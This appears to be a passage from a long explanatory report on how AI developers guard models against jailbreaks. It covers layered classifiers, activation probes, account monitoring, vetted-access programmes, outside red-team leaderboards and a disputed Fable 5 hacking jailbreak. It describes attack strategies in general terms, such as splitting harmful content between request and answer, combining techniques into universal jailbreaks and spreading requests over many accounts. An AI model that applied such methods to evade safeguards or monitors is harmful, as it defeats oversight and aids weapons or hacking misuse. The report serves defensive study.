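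The researchers then built a more practical version focused on chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of a set of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. Wrongful refusals rose more noticeably on questions about chemistry, so the average over all traffic understates the effect on honest users who ask them.

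In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude guarded in this way. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post with the same title as the paper, reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four people had by the end of the seventh, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The test was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told participants when an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic neither updated the classifiers nor acted against persistent users. But participants averaged only about 11 hours each, so a small, determined group could match their total effort.

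In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to fix a weakness in this design. The two classifiers judged the request and the answer separately, so an attacker could split harmful content between the request and the answer to make each look harmless. Such tricks often made the model less useful. One lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another lowered it to 49%. The difference between the two lower scores suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce performance less.

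The researchers' answer was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. It cost about 50% more to run than the earlier pair, so they added a much cheaper check in front of it. This check, called a linear probe, calculates a weighted sum of the main model's activations:

$$p(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(W^\top \psi + b)$$

Here $\psi$ is the list of activations, $W$ and $b$ are numbers learned in training, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The model has already computed the activations to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it takes about 377,000 operations per token for an open model with 27 billion weights, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The system sends exchanges that the probe flags as suspicious to the exchange classifier and combines the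 two scores.

The researchers had people attack each stage of the design. They counted an attack as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
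| Exchange classifier alone | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system needs much less extra computing than earlier versions. Anthropic estimates that it adds only about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. The evidence that it is also harder to break is weaker. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk attack, which was not universal. The same number of attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk attacks at the 2025 design's rate and about 1.7 at the rate for two classifiers in sequence. Finding only one is encouraging, but it could easily be luck. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

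Anthropic describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But in the newer comparison, the 2025 design refused only 0.073% of traffic, so most of the improvement seems to have come from retraining and recalibrating the classifiers rather than from the new architecture.

### Why the layers need to fail separately

Developers hope that one layer will catch what another misses. If three layers each miss 10% of harmful requests and their failures are independent, the share that gets past all of them is

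$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

or 0.1%. Without independence, the second and third numbers have to be the shares that those layers miss among the requests that have already got through. Suppose the second layer misses half of what the first missed, and the third misses 80% of what remains. Then $0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.04$, so 4% get through, forty times as many. If all three layers miss exactly the same requests, the total is 10%, and the second and third layers add nothing.

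Measurements suggest that real layers fall between these extremes. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts from their bounty programme against different combinations of defences. With refusal training alone, 14% of the attacks succeeded. Adding the classifier that reads requests cut this to 2%, and adding the one that reads answers cut it to 0.5%, so the last layer still stopped three quarters of the attacks that reached it. Cunningham and colleagues compared how different classifiers scored the same jailbreak attempts. Two separate classifiers agreed with each other more than the probe agreed with a separate classifier, and combining the probe with a classifier worked best. They trained the probe on the same kind of data as the others, so its advantage probably comes from using the model's activations instead of its text.

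Independence also affects how much a better layer improves the whole system. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the first model that the company rated at its Critical level of hacking ability. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the previous family. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, or by a factor of nearly five. If the layers were independent, the share that got past the whole system would fall by the same factor. But the attacks that still beat the refusals may be the ones that best hide their purpose, and a classifier is also likely to have trouble spotting those. OpenAI also cautions that automated attackers wrote the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreak tests to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to score worse.

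A skilled attacker also looks for prompts that get past all the layers at once. Such a prompt may keep working until the developer changes the system, whatever the average failure rate. The 0.1% figure applies to a random harmful request, so it doesn't measure the chance that a long search will find a universal jailbreak.

### Watching the account

The search for a working jailbreak leaves a record of blocked attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would be blocked 99 times on average before the first success. A single block is weak evidence of misuse, but dozens in a week are a reason to look more closely at a user. Anthropic suggests monitoring for users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers, investigating them, and updating the classifiers if those users have found a weakness.

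For accounts it considers high-risk, OpenAI combines Astra's stricter refusals with monitoring that uses more context, to catch abuse that isn't obvious from one exchange. The company warns that its extra checks may slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security. Some of these checks look for unauthorised actions by the model itself. When they stop a task in ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API ends.

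Repeated blocks are good evidence of misuse by someone who normally asks for recipes, but not by a virologist, whose ordinary work may set off the classifiers every day. Attackers can also spread their requests over many accounts so that no single account looks unusual. Anthropic says that companies that copy Claude's abilities often use thousands of fake accounts.

Monitoring also reduces privacy. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 was a problem for businesses with confidential data. Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers to develop Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that keeps the records in cloud storage the customer controls. By default, the customer's own staff do any human review. This protects confidentiality, but Anthropic then depends on customers to investigate their own employees. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with no data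 retention.

### Access for vetted users

Identity checks address the virologist's problem, because a company can relax its filters for people it has vetted and keep them strict for everyone else. Mythos 5 went first to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. Anthropic describes two routes to Mythos 5.1. The Cyber Verification Program, for security professionals, offers weaker models with reduced safeguards and will add Mythos later. The Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, has enrolled its first participants, who get safeguards designed for professional biology but still face the restrictions on hacking and other subjects.

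OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access for security work. Daybreak Blue lets approved users use a general model without the system-level filters on hacking. Daybreak Red gives them models that OpenAI trained specifically for security research and that refuse much less. OpenAI tested the difference on advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits.

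| Model and access | Advanced hacking requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference on this test, because the model's training already led it to refuse nearly every request. Refusal training stops most people who ask openly, and classifiers matter more against people who disguise what they want.

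Daybreak applicants have to verify their identity, accept limits on use and make legal declarations about their work. OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, which may favour large, established organisations. The rules are stricter for GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI launched on 5 November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model that looks for exploitable security flaws, confirms that they are real and is trained to stay within the limits its users set. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reported that it would go first to a small number of approved customers because of fears that it could supercharge cyberattacks. According to the software directory TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* page, even organisations with Daybreak Red access need separate approval, and output costs $100 per million tokens.

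Vetting therefore spares legitimate users many blocked requests, but they have to apply and wait for access. Some can't get access at all. When Mythos 5.1 was released, Anthropic was offering it only to a set of US organisations, so a hospital's security team in another country had to use a weaker model or the more restricted public one.

These programmes also concentrate risk in the approved accounts. Someone who steals a Daybreak Red login, or passes the checks and then misuses the access, does not need a jailbreak because the model refuses very little. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry additional risks. Since September 2026, it has required everyone with an individual Daybreak account to use a hardware security key, a physical device that makes a stolen password much less useful.

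## How hard deployed guardrails are to break

Many of the figures so far come from companies that tested their own guardrails. Outside groups have tested many of the same models, and their results vary greatly between models and sometimes for the same model.

### The UK institute's tests

In May 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) reported that simple attacks made four leading models answer 98 to 100% of a set of harmful questions. Guardrails that weak would hardly have slowed an attacker who made a modest effort.

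The best guardrails had improved a great deal by December 2025, when the institute (UK AISI for short) reviewed two years of its testing. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. In each case an expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would get the model to help with biological misuse. The search took 10 minutes for one model, because a publicly known jailbreak worked, and more than seven hours for the other, where the expert had to develop a new method. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

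The difference is about 40-fold, but it comes from a single search for each model, and search times depend partly on luck. If successes came at random, at the same steady rate for both models, the longer search would take at least 42 times as long as the shorter one in only about 5% of cases. So the better-defended model probably was harder to break, but the true ratio could be much smaller or larger than 40.

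The institute had still found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The stronger defences slowed the attack down, but the answers the institute got were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without guardrails.

Progress was also uneven. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find worked on some recent models, while specialists needed many hours to break others. The same model was often much easier to break on subjects other than biology, partly because companies build some classifiers for only one subject. Subjects with few legitimate uses are also easier to block without annoying honest customers. Even within a subject, models answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak.

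More capable models were not reliably better at resisting attacks. The institute found that models' scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks in a public competition ($R^2$ = 0.097). It concludes that the strength of guardrails depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into building and testing them. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if it can interpret a language or encoding that its classifier can't.

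The institute's 2026 results show that strong guardrails are still far from unbreakable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the model's safeguards as the company's strongest so far. The Decoder, a news site, reported that the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for hacking. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had flagged, including tasks that take the model many steps. OpenAI then updated its defences several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

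OpenAI's next family of models, GPT-5.6, had improved classifiers. According to the security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's safety document, UK AISI still found universal hacking jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks worked on long tasks and appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. In February 2026 the institute had also reported an automated attack that succeeded against the strongest classifiers.

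UK AISI's published hacking tests of the newest models mostly measure what those models can do without guardrails. For instance, the institute compared GPT-5.5's hacking ability with Claude Mythos's. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers tests with the hacking safeguards switched off, so the results don't show how well the guardrails on the public versions work.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

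The time an expert spends searching for a jailbreak is hard to compare across companies unless the same person attacks every model in the same way. For its AI Security Leaderboard, FAR.AI instead ran one fixed set of attacks on four flagship models in July 2026: xAI's Grok 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues collected 67 techniques, mostly from research papers, public code and online forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand.

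They tested these on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and hacking. Half were technical requests that experts had reviewed, and the other half were less technical but plainly harmful. An answer passed only if an AI grader judged that it was helpful, was relevant, and contained at least half of the harmful details on a prepared list.

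Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers used three stages. A combination first had to work on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of another 24. The researchers tested the remaining combinations on all 72 requests and called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 54 (75%). The first stage loses few good candidates, since a jailbreak that works on 75% of requests would pass it about 97% of the time. One that works on 10% would pass only about 0.5% of the time.

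| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

A jailbreak appears in the table if it was universal in at least one domain. Expertise made a large difference. For Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with about 6% of the random ones. The expert didn't tailor the combinations to any model, so a determined attacker could probably do better.

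The cheapest result was a $24 hacking jailbreak of Grok 4.5. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the $58 attack on that model as working in every domain, which seems to be a mistake. The full report defines the figure as the cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and the expert found no combinations that were universal for Grok 4.5 in biology, compared with ten for its predecessor, Grok 4.3. In the other four domains, the expert found about as many for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3, or more.

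The dollar figures estimate what an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would spend on requests to the model:

$$\text{cost} \approx \text{price per attempt} \times \text{combinations tried} \times \text{attempts per combination}$$

On Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 combinations succeeded, or about one in 16, compared with about one in 56 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers also adjusted for successful jailbreaks that were near-copies of one another, since versions of the same trick exploit the same weakness.

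For the other two models, $14,000 is a statistical lower bound, not the price of a jailbreak that anyone found. By a common rule of thumb, if 1,000 random tries all fail, the true success rate is probably below 3 in 1,000. With 100 million combinations, that still allows for up to 300,000 working jailbreaks. The expert's 500 failures make such a large number less likely, but they don't rule out a smaller one.

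The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. The researchers labelled 600 answers by hand and found that the automatic grader had missed 23.6% of the real successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. The chemistry and explosives results are less certain than the rest because the outside experts partly disagreed about whether some of those requests were realistic and clearly harmful.

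Timm and colleagues did not check whether the answers were correct or would help an attacker. They also left out all attacks that adapt to the model's responses, including some of the most powerful. FAR.AI therefore describes its leaderboard as a floor. A bad result shows that a model is easy to break, but a model can get a good result without being secure.

### A minimum standard

The same reasoning underlies FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A developer meets the standard if no known or easily discovered version of the listed attacks reliably gets useful help with hacking or with weapons that could cause mass casualties. FAR.AI chose this level because other companies already reach it with publicly described methods. It recommends monitoring a model's reasoning and activations, putting independent filters on requests and answers, training the model to prioritize the developer's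 instructions over the user's, and testing attacks in combination.

FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI services, or use it to decide which models need closer testing. It seems well suited to both, because failing it is a clear sign of neglect. Passing it may mean less over time, because developers can train their guardrails against the listed techniques without making a model much harder to break in other ways. FAR.AI plans to update the list as attacks and defences change.

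The leaderboard also gives some grounds for optimism about layered defences. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, has spent a decade studying how to make AI systems withstand attacks. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, he was until recently fairly pessimistic about whether effective defences were possible. The two models that withstood FAR.AI's test both come from companies that had spent more than a year building and repairing several layers of guardrails.

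### Why results for the same model differ

FAR.AI also tested GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak, although UK AISI had found one in six hours. The two groups' results for GPT-5.6 differ in much the same way. This is probably mainly because UK AISI's experts can study a refusal, change their approach and try again, while FAR.AI prepared all its attacks in advance.

The institute also had inside information about GPT-5.6's classifiers, so its search times may understate how long an attacker without that information would need. It tested the model before launch, and OpenAI had blocked the specific jailbreaks the institute found by the time FAR.AI ran its test.

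The results suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol's guardrails would stop most people who try techniques they found online, but that a skilled team could still get past them. Fable 5's clean result also needs careful interpretation, because the US government had restricted access to the model in June over a hacking jailbreak. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* said the jailbreak had already been addressed when the restrictions ended.

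Other testers count single harmful answers instead of universal jailbreaks, which makes guardrails look weaker. In July 2026 researchers at Cisco, a networking and security company, got major chatbots to give information about biological weapons within five turns of conversation. Their success rate reached 88%, and no model resisted completely (Constantin, 2026, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*). These results are consistent with FAR.AI's, because an attack that works on half the requests in a domain produces many harmful answers but falls well short of FAR.AI's 75% threshold.

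The threshold can also exaggerate differences between models. If the best jailbreaks for one model work on 80% of requests and those for another work on 70%, FAR.AI would report many universal jailbreaks for the first and none for the second. A patient attacker might not notice much difference between them.

### Newer models

FAR.AI's July figures predate GPT-6, Gemini 4 and Fable 5.2. More recent evidence comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful capabilities. The tracker gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds, based on both one-message attacks and longer conversations. The last column below shows how many attempts an attacker would need for a 50% chance of at least one successful biology jailbreak, if every attempt were independent.

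| Model (November 2026) | Chemical weapons, success per attempt | Biological weapons, success per attempt | Attempts for an even chance, biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 24 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 21 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 11 |

The Google model is again the weakest of the three, but the gap is far smaller than in FAR.AI's test. The two tests measure different things, so this doesn't show that Google has caught up. An even chance of success after 24 attempts also doesn't mean that an attacker could complete a whole weapons project, which would take many successful answers. Repeated failures would also give the company a reason to look at the account.

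Attackers' success rates vary widely around averages like these. In Gray Swan's public red-teaming, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of the messages got past a guardrail. Only 1,179 people ever succeeded, averaging about 133 successes each. For a company worried about skilled attackers, the best participants' results therefore matter more than the overall rate. Success rates also varied by model, from 0.3% per attempt for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in the latest contest, in November.

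A strong result for the whole system can hide a failure in one layer. In one test before GPT-6.2 Astra's release, SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, asked the model to help get dangerous DNA orders past DNA suppliers' screening. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early version refused only 2.1% of the requests with the biology classifiers switched off. Earlier models had refused all of them in the same conditions. With the full guardrails on, the new model also refused everything, because the classifiers blocked the requests.

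OpenAI supplied a corrected version, which refused every request even without classifiers. The test used plain requests rather than jailbreaks, so the 100% figures don't show how well the guardrails resist attack. But it did find a serious fault that a customer would never have noticed. If OpenAI had released the early version, the model would have refused almost no requests on this task from anyone who got past the classifiers.

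Guardrails also change after release. SecureBio regularly runs 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless, on released models. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that most models changed little between early October and early November 2026, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. A test result is therefore good evidence about a service only for a limited time, even when the model's name stays the same.

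Refusals alone are a poor measure of safety, because a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore introduces an index that combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones, and gives refusals more weight. The index covers harms that almost everyone condemns and includes a test with common jailbreak techniques. The company tests closed models through their developers' own services, and open-weight models without classifiers. It plans to add more sophisticated attacks later, so a high score today mainly shows resistance to fairly ordinary attacks.

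### Does one weak model defeat the rest?

FAR.AI argues that people will turn to a weaker model when a stronger one refuses, and its own researchers did so on a small scale. The closed models often refused to rate the harmful test requests, so the researchers used open-weight ones. They also used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, to write many of the requests.

FAR.AI had tested that model's guardrails in May 2026. According to *Security Stress Test* (2026), attackers with little skill got past them 98 to 100% of the time in every domain, including hacking, terrorism and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model still worked without changes. The UK institute had reported almost the same success rates for attacks on four leading models two years earlier.

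How much this matters depends on what the weaker model can do. An attacker with a limited budget will want the most useful model they can afford to break:

$$\text{best available help} = \max_{i \,:\, k_i \le B} c_i$$

Here $c_i$ is how much model $i$ can help with the attacker's task, $k_i$ is the cost of getting past its guardrails, and $B$ is the attacker's budget. Suppose the strongest model scores 90 for usefulness and costs 14,000 dollars to break, while a weaker one scores 70 and costs 58 dollars. An attacker with 1,000 dollars can break only the weaker model, so the best help they can get scores 70. Better guardrails on the weaker model would affect this attacker, but making the strongest model a hundred times harder to break would not.

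But the strong guardrails still limit the attacker to 70 instead of 90. That hardly matters if the task needs only 60, but if it needs 80, the guardrails on the strongest model are what stops the attack. So the weakest-model argument is convincing for tasks that many models can handle, and much less so for tasks that only the newest can.

Some harmful tasks are within reach of any frontier model, while others require the most capable ones. By late 2025, every frontier model that UK AISI tested was better than human experts at working out why a laboratory experiment had failed, so an attacker who wanted that help could choose whichever model had the weakest guardrails. The institute's hardest hacking exercise requires a model to break into a realistic company network whose designers left no deliberate way in. UK AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on it and announced that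 the two Astra models had solved it. For a task that difficult, a jailbreak for an older or weaker model is a poor substitute for one that works on the most capable models.

An attacker who jailbreaks a frontier model can expect to get most of its capabilities. Some jailbreaks do make a model less capable, as two did with Claude Opus 4, and this loss could in principle cancel out the strongest model's advantage. But Timm and colleagues cite newer research which found that the loss disappears as models become more capable.

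Security rankings can also change quickly. In August 2026 F5 (2026), which sells security products, ranked Grok 4.5 last for security and Fable 5 first. A later version of F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* has Grok 4.7 High in third place, ahead of Fable 5.1. F5 scores models differently from FAR.AI, so Grok 4.7 might still do badly on FAR.AI's test. But a company can improve its guardrails within months, and a closed model's developer can apply the improvements for every user at once, which nobody can do for copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

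For these reasons UK AISI doesn't expect guardrails to prevent all misuse. It sees their main value as delaying dangerous uses of a new ability while defenders start using the same ability and governments prepare. The institute calls this period an adaptation buffer. On this view, strong guardrails on one frontier model are worth having even if a weaker competitor will eventually offer the same help, as long as people use the time well.

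### The trouble with hours and dollars

Search times and dollar estimates make guardrails easy to compare, but neither measures the actual cost of an attack. FAR.AI's estimate includes the price a company charges for its model, so if OpenAI doubled its prices, GPT-5.6 Sol would appear twice as hard to break. The estimate also leaves out the cost of developing FAR.AI's tools and replacing accounts that a company closes.

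The two measures can also give very different impressions of the same guardrails. At an assumed 200 dollars an hour, the institute's six hours on GPT-5.5 would cost 1,200 dollars. FAR.AI's lower bound for the models on which it found nothing was more than ten times as high. Hiring an expert might therefore be much cheaper than searching at random. But an expert's hourly pay doesn't cover the years spent learning the work, and few people have the skill.

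The effort needed to find a jailbreak also doesn't show how much harm it could do. A person who finds a universal jailbreak can share it with thousands of others, who can then use it with almost no effort, but the company may block it within days. A jailbreak that takes seven hours to find and works for a year is a more serious problem than one that takes ten minutes to find and works for an afternoon.

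Companies try to keep old jailbreaks blocked. OpenAI retests its guardrails against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, and used new automated attacks to check its improvements to GPT-6 Astra. But Davies says that attackers' methods have also become more sophisticated as defences have improved, so an attack that now takes an expert seven hours may take much less time once others have worked out similar methods.

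There is still no agreed way to judge whether guardrails work or to compare them between models, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI. Without a common test, individual researchers' claims are hard to assess. In July 2026, for example, an independent red-teamer claimed to have a universal jailbreak that worked on all major models, but chose not to publish it.

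The claim is plausible for some of those models, given how many universal jailbreaks FAR.AI found in the same month. It would be much more surprising for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Publishing the method would let others check the claim, but also let them use the method. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell companies about such discoveries. Without one, outsiders can't easily tell a serious weakness from an exaggerated claim, and a company may not get the details it needs to fix a weakness.

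## The Fable 5 case and how to judge a jailbreak

In June 2026 a disputed jailbreak took one of the world's most capable AI models off the market for almost three weeks. The US government treated the jailbreak as a national security threat, while Anthropic considered it minor. They had no agreed scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is, and the industry has since begun to write one.

### From release to shutdown and back

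Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. By the end of that week the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get past Fable 5's guardrails on hacking through prompting. Amazon sells access to Claude through its cloud service and is a partner in Project Glasswing.

On Friday 12 June the government put both models under export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. The order covered foreign nationals in the United States and abroad. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that it would have applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including American customers whom the order still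 allowed to use them.

Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the report with the government and Amazon. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July. Glasswing partners outside the approved group, including the foreign ones, waited longer for Mythos 5.

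Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor. According to Bove, the Department of Defense had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. This history may have made it harder to negotiate a fix, but it doesn't show that the government's concern about the jailbreak was insincere.

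### What the bypass produced

With the Amazon technique, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker might use to break into a system, and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic had meant its classifiers to block this behaviour, so the guardrails failed.

Anthropic then tested whether less capable models could do the same. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify the vulnerabilities in the report. Eight models, including the small and fairly old Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. An attacker didn't need Fable 5 to get these particular results, and a US order against Anthropic didn't stop anyone from using Kimi.

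This is good evidence that the answers in the report were not very dangerous. It is weaker evidence about the technique, which might have worked on harder problems too. Suppose a program has 20 flaws that any recent model can find and five that only Mythos 5 can find. If the researchers test the technique only on the 20 easy ones, they will get the same result whether or not it would also get Fable 5 to find the other five. A better test would use the technique to ask Fable 5 for flaws that weaker models had failed to find.

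Anthropic says the technique exposed no hacking ability unique to Mythos. That may well be true, since Anthropic could run such tests itself and had two weeks to do so. But the evidence it published is the comparison on the report's own vulnerabilities, without success rates or the number of attempts. Those figures matter because a model that finds a flaw on the first try is much more useful to an attacker than one that finds it once in fifty tries.

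### The repair

Although Anthropic thought the bypass was harmless, it trained a new classifier to block it. The company reports that the classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Attackers can retry after being blocked, so it matters how much the model reveals when an attempt gets through. The 99% figure covers one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how Fable 5 would handle a new one.

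The new classifier made work harder for honest programmers by flagging more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The security benefit is less clear. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which could also find the same vulnerabilities. Unless Opus 4.8's own guardrails stopped the request, the user could have got much the same answer. The repair makes more sense as a precaution against harder uses of the technique, or as a concession to get the controls lifted. Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to settle, since it had recently filed for its stock market listing.

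Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Commerce Department that tests frontier models, examined the guardrails from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is a fair summary, the government's own testers thought highly of the guardrails whose failure had led to the order. But the summary comes from the company under review and includes no figures. A month later, FAR.AI provided independent support when it found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in its fixed set of attacks, though by then the model had the new classifier.

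Anthropic has since let Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, so customers can now openly ask for much of what the Amazon researchers needed a special technique to get.

### Was the shutdown justified?

The administration feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models and use them for attacks. Without its guardrails, Fable 5 would give anyone with an account the hacking ability of Mythos 5, which Anthropic ranks above all but the most skilled human experts. The government knew by the third day after launch that someone had found at least one way past the guardrails. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models seems to have come from the review that followed, so officials probably had to decide without it.

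That is a reasonable case for acting quickly, but a weaker one for the order the government chose. Export controls restrict access by nationality, but a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have kept the unrepaired model running for US passport holders in the country. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users were working on defence and did not need a jailbreak.

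Anthropic argues that making any model completely immune to jailbreaks is probably impossible. If so, no developer could meet a standard that takes a model off the market after a single bypass. The record supports this, since the UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for every system in its two-year review.

The objection is a good argument against a rule that forbids all jailbreaks, but it doesn't show that every model is safe to sell. If an ability were dangerous enough, the lack of a reliable guard would be a reason to offer it only to vetted users, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5. The company's case for releasing Fable 5 therefore depends on the claims that the jailbreaks people are likely to find will rarely unlock anything dangerous, and that Anthropic and its partners will usually find the serious ones first.

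Both sides moved towards settling such questions before a launch. Anthropic promised to give the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their planned guardrails. It also promised to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks. Delaying a release is much less disruptive than shutting a model down, because no customer depends on the model yet. But early testing would not have prevented every dispute, since people keep finding new jailbreaks after release.

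### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how far they get into what its classifiers block. In July 2026 it published a four-category list of what Fable 5's hacking classifiers were meant to stop.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it, developing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other models can't | Block until Anthropic can better confirm who is asking |
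| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models can also find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing malware | Allow |

A minor jailbreak gets answers only from the safety margin, which overlaps heavily with the low-risk category. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets the model to do something specific and actually dangerous, but little else. Anthropic usually rates these as low to moderate in severity and worries most about universal jailbreaks.

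Anthropic puts every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June in the minor group. This fits the list for most of what Amazon's technique produced, because other models could find the same vulnerabilities. It fits less well for the exploit demonstration, because the list puts exploit development in the high-risk category and its exception for what other models can do covers only finding vulnerabilities. A demonstration is far from a finished attack, but Fable 5 should have refused it by Anthropic's own categories. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the finding an alleged narrow jailbreak, which seems at least as accurate as "minor".

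The list also shows why the boundary is hard to enforce. Two customers can paste in different programs and ask whether the code has any security flaws. One program may contain a simple mistake that any model would notice, and the other a subtle flaw that only Mythos 5 could find. The first request is low-risk and the second high-risk, yet nobody can tell which is which from the wording of the question. A classifier that reads the answer has more information, but it still has to estimate what other companies' models could have found. A developer that wants to block the high-risk requests reliably will therefore block many low-risk ones.

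### Four measures of severity

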